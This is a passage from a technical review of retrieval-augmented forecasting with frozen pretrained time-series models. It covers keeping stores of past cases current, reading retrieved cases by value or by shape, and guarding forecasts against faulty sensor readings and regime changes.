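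SARAF had the lowest average MSE on five of eight datasets. Its MSE was 3.85% below that of RAFT, which retrieves by correlation alone, but more than half of that advantage came from the Exchange dataset. DLinear, a simple linear model without retrieval, had an even lower MSE on Exchange than SARAF, at 0.386.

The stationarity score describes a whole dataset, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so it may not reflect a change in one part of it. After the factory closure, the demand data would still score as stable, and SARAF would keep relying on the closest matches.

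### SARAF and separate patterns on a frozen model

*Decouple to Reuse* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested SARAF and other methods with a frozen pretrained model, Chronos-Bolt. SARAF lowered the MSE on seven of eight datasets, by 3.7% to 16.0%, but raised it by 6.3% on Exchange, the dataset that motivated the method. The mean absolute error rose on six of the eight, by 12% on Traffic. Since squaring gives large errors more weight, SARAF seems to have prevented some large misses while making ordinary forecasts worse. Training the added layers to minimise squared error could have this effect even if the retrieved cases were of little use.

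Wu and colleagues' own method, TimeFKA, doesn't retrieve whole windows. They argue that a window mixes patterns that recur elsewhere with details specific to its circumstances, and that the best trend and the best seasonal pattern for a query may come from different windows. For the demand series, one past week might have the right daily cycle and another the right gradual rise.

TimeFKA splits windows from a pretraining collection into trend and seasonal parts. It condenses each part into two sets of 256 typical patterns, without storing any continuations. For a new query, it looks up the closest trend and seasonal patterns separately, and a small trained add-on merges them into the frozen model's internal representation. With Chronos-Bolt as the frozen model, this lowered MSE on all eight datasets, by 3.8% to 16.6% (5.5% on Exchange). Using random patterns generally made forecasts worse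 than using none, so the gain doesn't come from the add-on alone.

However, the add-on had an advantage over Chronos-Bolt alone because it was trained on each target dataset. Wu and colleagues also trained it on weather data and applied it to ETTm2, a dataset from electricity transformers. They report that it beat a competing memory method there, but its MSE of 0.299 was higher than the 0.291 of Chronos-Bolt alone. Their opening example shows that recombined patterns match the query's past better than a whole retrieved window does, but on Exchange that kind of match failed to predict the future.

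### Training the search on usefulness

A search can also learn which cases improve the forecast, instead of assuming that similar ones do. For a past query with a known outcome, a case's usefulness is how much it reduces the forecast error. In the factory example, the weeks from before the closure increased the error by 175 MW, so their usefulness was −175 MW. A scoring model trained on many such values could rank the stored cases by expected usefulness, while the forecaster stays frozen. It could learn, for instance, that the weekday matters more than the exact shape of the morning peak.

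A scorer trained this way targets the right quantity, but only for the period that supplied its training outcomes. Last year's weeks were useful before the closure, and a scorer trained then would keep scoring them highly afterward. TimeFKA's add-on has the same limitation, because it learns from past outcomes how to use the patterns. Other methods train the forecaster itself, so it is no longer frozen. According to *Beyond Extrapolation*, RAFT learns to use retrieved cases during its own training, and Tire and colleagues obtained further gains on most datasets by fine-tuning Chronos on inputs with retrieved cases.

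### What wrong examples cost

*A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (Saha and Shmakov, 2026) presents iAmTime, a pretrained model with 300 million parameters that learns to work from examples. Each example consists of an input and the correct output, with markers separating the two. These markers help the model distinguish the examples from the query, whereas RAF joins them into one series and the model has to infer which part is which. The same frozen model can forecast, fill gaps or classify, depending on the examples.

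Saha and Shmakov altered the examples and measured the effect. The skill score is the percentage improvement over a simple seasonal forecast on single-series tasks. The other column gives the error on a second benchmark, where lower is better.

| Examples supplied | Skill score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.80 | 0.354 |
| Correct, in a different order | 37.81 | 0.354 |
| Outputs hidden | 36.77 | 0.347 |
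| Outputs swapped between examples | 30.92 | 0.491 |
| From an unrelated task | 20.36 | 0.912 |
| None | 37.10 | 0.351 |

Correct examples raised the skill score by 0.7 points and slightly increased the error on the second benchmark. Swapping the examples' outputs lowered the score by 6.2 points compared with no examples, about nine times the gain from correct examples. On tasks with several series or with covariates, correct examples left the skill score unchanged. They matter far more when the model must infer the task, as in classification, where accuracy was 81% with correct examples and 21% without any.

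The unrelated examples came from another kind of task, such as classification, not from another domain or period, so we can learn little from them about the effect of a badly matched week of demand. The swapped outputs are closer to what happens after a regime change, because each input is realistic but its continuation is wrong. Training made iAmTime rely on its examples, so a model without that training might lose less from bad examples and gain less from good ones.

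If a correct case gains 0.7 points and a wrong one loses 6.2, retrieval helps only when more than about 90% of the retrieved cases are correct. This estimate is rough because the experiment altered all the examples at once, and real cases are rarely entirely right or wrong.

### Testing the search on recent data

The engineer can test retrieval on recent dates, the same way they test the length of the window. The test needs four forecasts from the same frozen model: one without retrieval, one with the most similar cases, one with similar cases that also match the season and weekday and don't overlap, and one with random cases. The store must contain only data that were available when the forecast was made, including the continuations, so it must exclude a window that ended the day before, because its continuation was not yet complete.

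People are most likely to leave out the comparison with random cases. If random cases do as well as similar ones, the search contributes nothing, and any gain over the plain forecast comes from the extra input or from averaging. A longer window might then achieve the same gain with less computation.

The number of cases to retrieve also needs testing. Zhou and colleagues found that retrieving more cases kept lowering the error on the Electricity dataset but could raise it on ETTh2 at longer forecast lengths. Correlation is a reasonable first choice for measuring similarity, because Tire and colleagues found it was among the best two of the four measures they compared, on both long and short queries.

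## Keeping the store of past cases current

A search can return only what is in the store. Many retrieval methods use a static store, which they build once from the training data and never add to. A streaming store takes in new observations throughout deployment.

The newest case in a static store gets a day older with every day of use. Let T be the time when training ends, t the time of the forecast and H the number of steps to forecast. A case needs a complete continuation of H steps, so the last window in a static store ended at T − H. Its age at the time of the forecast is

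t − T + H

In a streaming store, the newest case always has age H. Suppose an engineer builds a static store for day-ahead demand forecasts on 31 December. On 30 June, its newest case is 182 days old, compared with one day for a streaming store.

*FreshCast* measures how much this matters on Traffic, a dataset of 862 hourly road-traffic series. For each query, it used the known outcomes to identify the ten past cases that would have been most useful. Of these, 95% were newer than every case in a static store. The dataset covers two years, with 70% for training, 10% for validation (tuning) and 20% for testing, so the static store was 73 days out of date when testing began and 219 days when it ended. Data recorded after training made up an eighth of the available history at the start of the test and 30% at the end, far less than their 95% share of the most useful cases.

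The usual searches did not correct for this. With each of five search rules, at least 95.8% of the retrieved cases came from near the query's time of day, but a window from last year can match the daily cycle as well as one from last week.

### Why the error grows with age

The theory in *FreshCast* treats a series as a level m plus a repeating pattern ψ, scaled by an amplitude a, plus noise ε:

y = m + aψ + ε

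The pattern has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, and the noise has variance σ². Suppose a forecaster takes a case of age τ from the same point in the cycle and uses its continuation, unchanged, as the forecast. The pattern cancels out of the comparison except where its amplitude has changed. If the changes and the noise are independent, the expected squared error is

D(τ) + A(τ) + 2σ²

D(τ) is the average squared change in the level over a time τ, and A(τ) is the same quantity for the amplitude. The noise counts twice because the old reading and the new outcome each have their own noise.

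For example, suppose the level has risen by 100 MW since the stored case, the amplitude has risen by 30 MW and the noise has a standard deviation of 40 MW. The three terms are 10,000, 900 and 3,200. They add up to 14,100, and the square root of that gives a typical error of 119 MW. Averaging many cases of the same age can remove at most the 1,600 that comes from noise in the old readings, and it doesn't reduce the 10,000 from the change in level.

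On six datasets, the level term accounted for 81% to 99% of the growth in error with age. These percentages exclude the noise term, which contributes to the total error but is the same at every age.

The level term doesn't always keep growing, however. If the level wanders at random, D(τ) rises in proportion to age. If it follows an annual cycle that swings by s on either side of its mean, then, with τ in days,

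D(τ) = s²(1 − cos(2πτ/365))

With s = 500 MW, the typical level error is 500 MW for a case three months old, 707 MW for one six months old, and zero for one exactly a year old. If demand has also grown by 100 MW over the year, the year-old case is off by 100 MW, still much less than the three-month-old one. *FreshCast* reports this pattern on ETTh2, where the most useful cases came from a year earlier.

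### Reading a case by value or by shape

Reading a case by value means using the recorded continuation as it stands. Reading it by shape means moving the continuation to the query's level and rescaling it to the query's amplitude:

ŷ = μ_q + (σ_q / σ_c)(y_c − μ_c)

Here μ_q and σ_q are the mean and standard deviation of the query window, μ_c and σ_c are those of the stored window, and y_c is the value that followed the stored window.

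Suppose the stored window has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the next value was 112. The query has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15. If we reuse the stored value, the forecast is 112. If we reuse the shape instead, we start from the fact that 112 was 1.2 standard deviations above the stored mean. The forecast should be equally far above the query's mean, which gives 150 + 1.2 × 15 = 168.

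The shape reading is right if the series has moved to a new level but kept its pattern, as when a town has grown, while the value reading is right if the old level still applies to the period being forecast. For example, if the query's mean is 150 only because of a four-day heatwave that ends tonight, the value reading's 112 may be close and the shape reading's 168 far too high. The value reading also suits very recent cases, because the level has had little time to change and the shape reading adds errors by estimating means and deviations from short windows.

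The researchers compared the two readings on about 8.3 million cases. The errors are medians in standardised units:

| Age of the case | Error by value | Cases where shape was better |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 days | 0.37 | 27% |
| 16–32 weeks | 1.22 | 72% |

The shape reading had a median error between 0.40 and 0.48 at every age and became the better choice in more than half of cases at two to four weeks. On Traffic, where the level changed little, the value reading was the better choice at every age.

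The shape reading has a weakness that the medians don't show. In 1% to 3% of cases, rescaling enlarged the old continuation more than tenfold because the stored window was nearly flat. If the stored window's deviation in the example were 0.5 instead of 10, a continuation only 2 units above the window's mean would become a forecast of 210. FreshCast therefore sets a minimum for the stored deviation.

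Using only the shape of a stored case also requires that the average level not shift within the query window. If demand fell by 400 MW at all hours two days ago and the window covers four days, the window's mean, μ_q, reflects only half the drop. The forecast will then be about 200 MW too high, even if the stored case is otherwise perfect.

*TabPFN-TSRA* presents a retrieval method for forecasting with TabPFN that corrects for level shifts during the search, when it correlates past windows with the query. It then aligns the retrieved segments in time and gives them to TabPFN as table features. In principle, TabPFN can learn from the labelled rows how far each segment lies above or below the current series, so the adjustment doesn't have to follow a fixed formula. On 11 benchmark datasets, the method had an 82% win rate in mean absolute error against earlier TabPFN forecasters that summarise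 the history instead of retrieving from it. A win rate doesn't measure the size of the gains, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the level correction from that of retrieval itself.

### How FreshCast uses a streaming store

FreshCast combines both readings in five steps:

1. It adds each new observation to the store as it arrives.
2. For each query, it collects up to 16 seasonal cases, from the same time of day on the last eight days and the same time of week in the last eight weeks. It reads these by value.
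3. It also finds the 200 windows most similar to the query in shape, and reads their continuations by shape.
4. A small network with about 5,000 parameters scores every case on 11 descriptors, including its similarity, its age and the gap between its level and the query's. The weighted average of the readings is the retrieval forecast r.
5. The final forecast is f + w(r − f), where f is the frozen model's forecast and w is the correction weight, estimated on validation data before deployment.

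Only the store changes during deployment. The small network never receives f, so the same network works with any forecaster.

The main experiments cover ten forecasters and seven datasets. None of the forecasters is pretrained; the researchers trained each one on the dataset in question and then froze it. They used three input lengths and four forecast lengths, but did not run one forecaster at the longest input, which leaves 812 settings. FreshCast lowered the MSE in 782 of them, left the forecast unchanged in 20 and raised the MSE in ten, by at most 3.0%. The average reduction was 14.0% with 96 input steps and 5.7% with 720.

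To find out how much of this came from the new observations, the researchers stopped adding cases to the store when training ended. The table shows the change in MSE, relative to the frozen forecaster alone, for three of the forecasters: MLP (a simple neural network), iTransformer and CycleNet (which models repeating cycles explicitly).

| Forecaster | Input steps | Streaming store | Static store |
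|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 96 | −11.5% | 0.0% |
| iTransformer | 96 | −12.6% | −0.7% |
| CycleNet | 96 | −9.7% | +0.7% |
| MLP | 720 | −4.9% | +0.7% |
| iTransformer | 720 | −8.7% | −0.6% |
| CycleNet | 720 | −5.0% | +1.5% |

Freezing the store removed almost all of the gain. Part of the loss comes from the correction weight, which the researchers set on the validation period, when the frozen store was more up to date than it was during the test. In the test period, the weight was too high in 17 to 26 of the 28 combinations of dataset and forecast length, depending on the forecaster and input length.

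Further checks suggest that the gain comes from each series' own history. It disappeared when the researchers replaced a series' store with that of another series. When they left the latest H steps out of the store, the error rose by less than 2%, so the gain does not depend on those readings.

### Whether new observations are enough

Adding new observations to the store of RAFT, another retrieval method, did not close its gap with FreshCast. With a store that grew during the test, RAFT's trained models improved by 3.1% at 96 input steps and not at all at 336 or 720. An MLP with FreshCast still had an MSE 10.1%, 5.0% and 4.4% lower at the three lengths. Refreshing the store was therefore not enough to repair an existing system. However, RAFT had learned to use cases from a static store and the researchers did not retrain it, so it might gain more if its training also used recent cases.

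Storing the new data helped more than using it to update the forecaster's parameters. Daily fine-tuning of two forecasters lowered their error by only 0.10%. The effects of six methods designed for continual updating on iTransformer's error ranged from a 5.8% reduction to a 1.9% increase, while FreshCast lowered it by 12.5%. FreshCast's developers ran all these comparisons themselves, mostly with the settings recommended in the other methods' papers or code.

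The evidence for pretrained predictors comes from two models, Chronos-Bolt and Sundial, both used without further training and given the last 512 steps. FreshCast lowered the MSE of Chronos-Bolt by 9.7% and that of Sundial by 6.9%. It made Chronos-Bolt worse in none of 28 settings and Sundial worse in two.

These gains may be partly due to the short input. Chronos-Bolt gained 12% to 18% on the three datasets recorded every 10 or 15 minutes, where 512 steps cover less than a week. It gained only 2% to 6% on three of the four hourly datasets, where 512 steps cover three weeks, but 11% on the fourth, Traffic. In the main experiments, the gains also shrink as the input grows, because a longer window already contains much of what retrieval would add.

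FreshCast takes most of its cases from the last 112 days, which fit within Chronos-2's input limit for half-hourly data. An engineer using Chronos-2 should first check whether a longer input window gives the same improvement. *FreshCast* includes no test with an input that long.

### Compact memories in place of a store

Some methods replace the store with a compact memory, a small trained module. Lyu, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Memory*, build one in four steps:

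1. For each window in the training data, they search the rest of the training data for similar windows.
2. They shift each retrieved continuation by the difference between the recent means of the query and the stored window, and combine the results into a distribution of possible futures.
3. They train the module on the true outcomes and, wherever retrieval beat the frozen model, on the retrieved distribution as well.
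4. In use, they blend the module's forecast with the frozen model's in fixed proportions.

The correction in step 2 changes the level but not the amplitude. If the recent means equal the window means in the earlier example, the correction would give 112 + 50 = 162, which is between the value and shape readings.

Across four pretrained models and eight datasets, TS-Memory lowered the MSE by 5.8% on average and the mean absolute error by 2.1%, with some improvement in every combination. Its errors for Chronos-Bolt alone match those in *FreshCast* to three decimals on all seven datasets that the two papers share, so their MSEs can stand side by side:

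| Dataset | Chronos-Bolt alone | With TS-Memory | With FreshCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.448 | 0.421 | 0.423 |
| ETTh2 | 0.367 | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| ETTm1 | 0.421 | 0.381 | 0.344 |
| ETTm2 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.256 |
| Weather | 0.263 | 0.239 | 0.218 |
| Electricity | 0.159 | 0.155 | 0.152 |
| Traffic | 0.435 | 0.425 | 0.387 |

FreshCast is better on five of the seven datasets, probably in part because it had access to observations from the test period as they arrived, whereas TS-Memory's module had only the training data. TS-Memory is better on ETTh2, where cases from a year earlier were the most useful. Its training data include that season, while FreshCast reads by value only cases from the last eight weeks.

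Lyu and colleagues report that retrieval beat the frozen model on 83.5% of training windows, and on 99.4% even for exchange rates, but these percentages may greatly overstate how often retrieval would help in use. As they describe it, the search excludes only the query window itself. It could still retrieve a window that starts one step later, whose continuation contains all but one of the outcomes to be predicted. This does not expose any test data.

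*MEMTS* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) excludes such overlapping windows. Its module produces several possible futures instead of a single average, and training matches each one to a different retrieved continuation. A second component, trained on other datasets, sets how much these futures change the frozen model's forecast at each step.

The reported gains are sometimes very large. On PEMS04, a traffic dataset, MEMTS cut the MSE of a small Chronos-Bolt model from 2.214 to 0.775 when forecasting 96 steps ahead. At 720 steps, it cut the error only from 0.574 to 0.559. Oddly, the model's error without MEMTS was almost four times as large for the shorter forecast. The paper's speed test used 96 steps of input for 96-step forecasts and 512 for 720-step forecasts. If the accuracy tests did the same, the model had only eight hours of five-minute data for the short forecast, which is less than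 one daily cycle. A longer input window might then have brought much of the same gain without MEMTS.

Yu and colleagues also claim that MEMTS improves models after fine-tuning. But they list the same average errors for the original and fine-tuned versions of all five models on all six datasets. Either the fine-tuning had no effect or its results are missing from the table, so the comparison can't support the claim.

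MEMTS and TS-Memory are both faster than retrieval. MEMTS's module took about 1.1 milliseconds for a batch of 32 queries, compared with roughly 160 milliseconds for a search of 100,000 cases. TS-Memory increased the time per query from 3.5 to about 3.7 milliseconds, while two retrieval methods took between 4.3 and 10.5 milliseconds. These differences could matter in high-frequency trading, but not for a demand forecast made every half hour. FreshCast needed 1.25 seconds on a single processor thread to forecast all 862 Traffic series, which receive new values hourly.

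A compact memory is harder to update than a streaming store, which needs only the new reading. To add the same information to TS-Memory, the engineer has to repeat the search, retrain the module and tune the blend again. Lyu and colleagues leave continual updates to future work and warn that abrupt regime changes may make the method less reliable. Until someone retrains it, a compact memory goes out of date just as a static store does. With monthly retraining, its newest case would be at most about a month old, which is roughly the age at which old values start to do worse than old shapes.

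### What to keep and what to forget

The main reason to restrict a streaming store is that the search can return outdated cases instead of current ones. Storage is rarely a good reason to delete cases, even though the store can grow without limit. A year of half-hourly readings for one series takes up about 140 kilobytes, and FreshCast used 1.16 GiB of memory for the 862 Traffic series. The survey *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (2026) separates choosing which records to recall for a query from managing what to write, revise or forget.

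The simplest rule is to search only recent data. FreshCast searches every window from the last 112 days plus 500 older ones chosen at random. Shortening the recent period to 28 days changed the average error by about 0.1 percentage points. Leaving out the 500 older windows made no difference with 96 input steps and raised the error by 0.2 points with 720. On these datasets, a month of recent data was nearly enough. However, the test periods lasted only ten weeks to seven months, so the results provide little evidence on whether to keep several years of data.

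Recent data are not enough when a season returns. At the start of summer, the last 112 days contain only spring and the end of winter. FreshCast's random older windows may include last summer, but the method reads them by shape, which discards the summer level. The FreshCast paper suggests keeping distant cases by season but does not test this. For the Victorian series, an engineer could add the weeks around the same date in previous years and compare reading them by shape with reading them by value on last summer's outcomes. Reading by value would preserve the seasonal level but might need a correction for growth since those years.

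*SAM-kNN Regressor for Online Learning in Water Distribution Networks* (2022) describes another approach, a nearest-neighbour method that keeps old cases only if they don't contradict recent ones. Its short-term memory holds the latest observations, and its long-term memory holds the older ones it has kept. The method makes predictions from each memory and from both together, and uses whichever option currently has the lowest error. It doesn't involve a pretrained predictor, but a frozen forecaster with several stores could select among them in the same way.

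Deleting stored cases because they disagree with new data is risky. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (2026) points out that such methods may permanently discard data on uncertain evidence of a change, and that apparent outliers can later turn out to represent a new pattern. After the factory closure, for instance, the high evening peaks from earlier weeks disagree with every new observation, but the forecast will need those cases if the factory reopens in autumn.

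Excluding cases from the search is safer than deleting them. The engineer can keep the complete record in an archive, mark the date of the closure, and build the searchable store from the weeks since then. If the factory reopens, the engineer can restore the earlier weeks in minutes instead of waiting for new cases to accumulate.

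## Keeping anomalies and faults from misleading the model

A store that takes in every new observation will include faulty ones. When the demand meter logs zeros for three hours, it adds six false readings to the record. A stored case starts at every half-hour and covers a week plus the following day, called the continuation, so 389 cases contain at least one of these zeros. In 53 of them, at least one zero falls in the continuation, which feeds directly into a forecast.

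The zeros are anomalies, meaning readings that do not fit the pattern around them. Some anomalies are faults in the record, while others are real events, such as a power cut. Removing faults keeps them from distorting the forecast, but removing a real event can leave the model with no example from which to predict the next one.

### How one bad reading reaches the forecast

Anomalies mislead a model most directly when they appear in the query window. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test in which models continued a sine wave containing outliers. Chronos-Bolt takes in values as continuous numbers, so large outliers dominated its internal representation of the wave, and its forecasts got worse as the outliers grew. The original Chronos, which sorts values into a fixed set of bins, did better on average but was less consistent,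 and it sometimes added an outlier of its own to the forecast.

A spike also affects the correct readings around it, because most pretrained forecasters rescale each window by its mean and standard deviation. Suppose a window holds 100 readings with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault replaces one of them with 50. The mean rises to 0.5 and the variance to

(99 × 1² + 50²) / 100 − 0.5² ≈ 25.7

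The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 5.1, so rescaling shrinks every normal reading about fivefold. This makes the usual cycle look almost flat beside a spike of 9.8. The model later multiplies its output by 5.1 to return to the original units, which also multiplies any error it made on the flattened cycle.

Chronos-2 and *t0* also apply the arcsinh function, which compresses large values. This reduces the spike from 9.8 to about 3, but the normal readings stay at a fifth of their size because the models apply arcsinh after dividing by the standard deviation. A longer window helps more, because the same spike among 8,192 readings raises the standard deviation only to 1.14.

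The inflated standard deviation also affects forecasts made from retrieved cases. In the earlier example of reading a case by shape, the forecast was 150 + 1.2 × 15 = 168. If a spike in the query raises its standard deviation from 15 to 75, the forecast becomes 150 + 1.2 × 75 = 240, before counting the change in the mean.

Faults can also distort the search. If six readings equal to the mean are replaced with zeros in a week of demand with a mean of 5,000 MW and a standard deviation of 500 MW, the week's correlation with its correct version falls to 0.60. Another week with zeros in the same six positions, but otherwise unrelated, has a correlation of 0.64 with the faulty week, so the search would rank it above the correct version.

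A compact memory dilutes a fault but can keep it for longer. If a stored pattern is the average of 20 evenings, 19 recorded at 5,000 MW and one wrongly recorded as zero, the pattern shows 4,750 MW. The memory doesn't store the evenings separately, so the engineer can't delete the bad one and has to rebuild the memory.

### What a benchmark of faults found

In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 forecasting models on six datasets. They compared each model's forecast of the next 96 steps from a clean 336-step history with its forecast from a copy containing an artificial fault. They placed the faults where they were likely to do the most harm, such as near a peak, near a change in the series, or where hiding the readings strongly altered a reference model's forecast.

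The table shows the median increase in mean squared error (MSE) for five of the models. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai are pretrained, and Zhao and colleagues used them without further training. The naive forecast repeats the last reading, and the LSTM is a small neural network trained on each dataset.

| Fault in the history | TimesFM | Chronos | Moirai | Naive | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spike or brief shift, with distorted timing | 8% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
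| Related series stop moving together as usual | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trend, cycle and noise change, and blocks of readings go missing | 87,200% | 69,000% | 45,800% | 27,400% | 9% |
| A sensor fails, and its error spreads to other series | 10,200% | 5,800% | 4,900% | 2,100% | 8% |

The first two faults raised each model's median error by at most 18%. The other two caused every case in which a model's error grew at least tenfold.

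To compare the models overall, Zhao and colleagues use a robustness ratio:

r = MSE from the faulted history / MSE from the clean history

A ratio of 1 means the fault made no difference. The three pretrained models had the worst average ratios of the 21 models, at 555 for TimesFM, 512 for Chronos and 366 for Moirai. On clean data, TimesFM ranked 2nd by MSE, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th, so only TimesFM fits Zhao and colleagues' description of all three as top-tier on such data.

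A ratio can be high just because the clean error is small. Zhao and colleagues answer that the result does not depend on the ratio, because the pretrained models also had the largest absolute increases in MSE, between 152 and 165, followed by the naive forecast at 128. But both measures are averages dominated by a few extreme settings. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by median percentage increase instead, Moirai came 10th, Chronos 17th and TimesFM 18th. iTransformer, which is not pretrained, came last.

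The benchmark compares the forecast with the original future, which continues the old trend and cycle even when the fault gives the history new ones. A model that follows the change therefore scores worse, although after a real regime change the future would follow the new pattern. A model that ignored its input would have a perfect ratio of 1.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models fail because they rely on strong learned priors, such as an expectation of smooth series and regular cycles, which mislead them when a fault changes those patterns. They did not test this hypothesis. The naive forecast has no learned priors, yet its average MSE rose from 1.2 to 129.5, compared with 162.7 for TimesFM, so much of the error could come simply from continuing the faulty history. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) argues more generally that corrupting a model's input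 shows how far its accuracy falls, but not how the model behaves when the underlying process changes.

The faults are artificial, so the benchmark can't show how often such failures occur in practice. But it suggests that engineers should worry more about a sensor that drifts or sticks for days than about a single spike.

### Marking faults as missing

Once an engineer knows that a reading is wrong, the simplest remedy is to mark it as missing. *t0* leaves missing steps out of the mean and standard deviation, so the wrong reading no longer distorts the scaling.

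Its developers measured how much gaps worsen forecasts by deleting either scattered readings or continuous blocks from the history in 12 tasks. They used the same gaps for all three models. The table shows the increase in CRPS, a score that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome (lower is better).

| History deleted | Pattern | t0-alpha | Chronos-2 | TiRex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
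| 10% | Scattered | 12% | 7% | 11% |
| 10% | Blocks | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 50% | Scattered | 31% | 18% | 32% |
| 50% | Blocks | 28% | 11% | 17% |
| 75% | Scattered | 56% | 27% | 50% |
| 75% | Blocks | 42% | 22% | 36% |

Scattered gaps reduced accuracy more than blocks of missing readings did, which surprised the developers. They attribute this to t0-alpha processing the series in patches of 32 steps, since scattered gaps damage nearly all of the patches. With 10% of readings missing at random, only about 3% of patches remain complete. Chronos-2 did best, partly because it forecast the series in each dataset jointly and could use one to compensate for gaps in another.

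The three hours of zeros are less than 1% of a two-week window, so marking them as missing should do little harm. But these averages don't isolate gaps just before the forecast, which could matter more.

Finding the faults is harder. A filter can compare each reading with the median for the same half-hour on recent days, and measure the usual spread as the median distance from that median. A single spike barely changes either median. Physical limits also help, since demand across a whole region is never zero in normal operation.

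Scaling the data by its median and spread before calling the model does not help with Chronos-2 or TimesFM 2.5, because their own rescaling cancels it. The engineer has to change the spike itself. In the earlier example, capping the spike of 50 at 5 lowers the standard deviation from 5.1 to 1.1. Capping suits readings that may be real but exaggerated, while a reading that is certainly false is better marked as missing.

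Developers can also prepare a model for faults before releasing it. *The Simulacrum* (2026) describes pretraining on simulated series to which the generator adds outliers, gaps, level shifts and measurement noise.

### Supplying examples of normal behaviour

*RATFM* (Maru and Sato, 2025) detects anomalies by giving the model an example of normal behaviour instead of setting limits for each kind of data. The model forecasts the next 96 steps, and a large gap between forecast and reading counts as an anomaly. On unfamiliar data, the model forecasts even normal readings badly, which causes false alarms.

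RATFM therefore searches other series from the same domain for the window most correlated with the query. It places that window and its continuation in front of the query, in the same order as RAF. Maru and Sato trained two pretrained models, Time-MoE and Moment, to use such examples. They tested on 250 series from nine domains, including heartbeats and power demand, and always left the test domain out of training. The score below measures how well a model separates abnormal from normal readings, without setting an alarm threshold. A model that guessed at random would score about 50%.

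| Version | Time-MoE | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.7% | 70.6% |
| Given an example, without training | 65.9% | 69.0% |
| Trained on the other domains, no examples | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| RATFM | 76.1% | 74.3% |
| Trained on the test domain | 79.1% | 77.4% |

All versions of each model had the same total input length, so RATFM's gain does not come from extra input. The example helped only after training and made the unchanged models worse, so an engineer with a frozen forecaster can't assume that adding a normal week will protect it. iAmTime avoids this problem because its original training included examples. Saha and Shmakov report that it detects anomalies with no further training.

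Data also shouldn't be deleted automatically just because a detector flags it. At the threshold Maru and Sato chose, only about 13% of the readings that RATFM flagged with Time-MoE were anomalous, so deleting all of them would remove mostly good data. Adding a normal example to the context doesn't repair a faulty input either. In one of their error cases, an anomaly in the input made the next forecast inaccurate, and the detector then flagged the normal readings that followed.

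Other detectors reconstruct the input instead of forecasting, on the assumption that they will reproduce abnormal parts badly. A powerful pretrained model may reproduce those parts well and miss the anomaly. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model*, address this with MOMEMTO, which adds a memory of normal patterns to Moment:

1. Each pattern in the memory starts as the average internal representation of randomly chosen series from one domain.
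2. For each training series, the model selects the most similar patterns.
3. A gate g, between 0 and 1, updates each selected pattern to (1 − g) × the old pattern + g × a contribution from the current series.
4. The model reconstructs the series from its own representation and the selected patterns, which pull the result towards normal behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues report better detection on 23 datasets than the methods they compared against. They also report an improvement over Moment alone, especially with few training examples.

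Training sets the gate to reduce the reconstruction error, not to check whether a series is normal, so an abnormal series can still enter the memory. With g = 0.3, that series would make up 30% of the pattern at first, but less than 1% after ten updates from normal series. If it came in the last update, its share would stay at 30%, because the memory stops changing when training ends. Fixing the memory also keeps later faults out, but after the factory closure it would still contain the old evening peaks as normal.

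Neither study tests whether its method improves forecasts from faulty data. For forecasting, it is therefore more cautious to use either method as a filter and have a person check its alarms.

### Keeping doubtful readings out of the search

A streaming store could leave out doubtful readings until someone has checked them. The evidence for this is indirect. The *FreshCast* experiments suggest that briefly withholding the newest readings does little harm, but Xie and colleagues list robust rules for updating memories as an open problem.

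The engineer can keep the doubtful readings in the archive but exclude every case that contains them from the search, as with the weeks before the factory closure. For the three hours of zeros, this excludes 389 of the roughly 17,000 cases in a year, or about 2%. The rule has to cover continuations as well as windows, because a case with a clean window can still have six zeros in its continuation.

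### Rare events worth keeping

A filter that removes three hours of zeros after a meter fault would also remove three hours of zeros from a real power cut. Those zeros are useful for forecasting if another cut is coming. In a test on minute-by-minute household electricity data, forecasters had to predict consumption during a scheduled outage. The history contained one earlier outage, and an additional input marked when the new one would occur.

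After further training on inputs of up to about a million steps, one forecaster predicted the outage almost exactly, even when the earlier one was two million minutes (3.8 years) back. The released Chronos-2 model accepts less than six days of such data, so it could use the earlier outage only if it fell within that span. The further training included artificial series with rare, marked events, so other models that accept long inputs may not do as well. If a filter had deleted the earlier outage, no model could have learned from it.

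The readings alone may not show whether an event was real, so the engineer needs a second source. If neighbouring meters also fell to zero, or the maintenance log records a power cut, the event was real. If the other meters showed normal readings, the fault was probably in the meter, and the engineer should mark its readings as missing.

For a real event, the engineer should also check whether its cause will be present in the forecast period. If another outage is scheduled, the engineer should keep the earlier one and mark both with a covariate. Without the marker, the model cannot predict when the zeros will return. If no outage is planned, the engineer can hide the event from this forecast but keep it in the archive.

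### When an anomaly starts a new regime

The first evening after the factory closure also looks like an anomaly. Demand peaks at 5,000 MW instead of 5,400 MW, and one reading isn't enough to tell whether the drop will last.

Readings from more evenings can help to show whether a meter fault or a lasting change caused the drop. Suppose that faults cause such a drop 12 times a year and lasting changes cause one once a year. After the first low evening, the odds are 12 to 1 in favour of a fault. If a fault has a one-in-ten chance of continuing into each further evening, while a lasting change always continues, the odds fall to 1.2 to 1 after the second low evening and 0.12 to 1 after the third. The probability of a lasting change is then about 89%.

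A badly designed filter can prevent the model from using this evidence. If the filter calculates its limits only from accepted readings, it may reject the new level every evening and never update the limits. The engineer can avoid this by calculating the limits from all readings, or by requiring a review after three rejections in the same direction. Tuning the filter on the benchmark from Zhao and colleagues would make the problem worse, because future readings in that benchmark always return to the old pattern.

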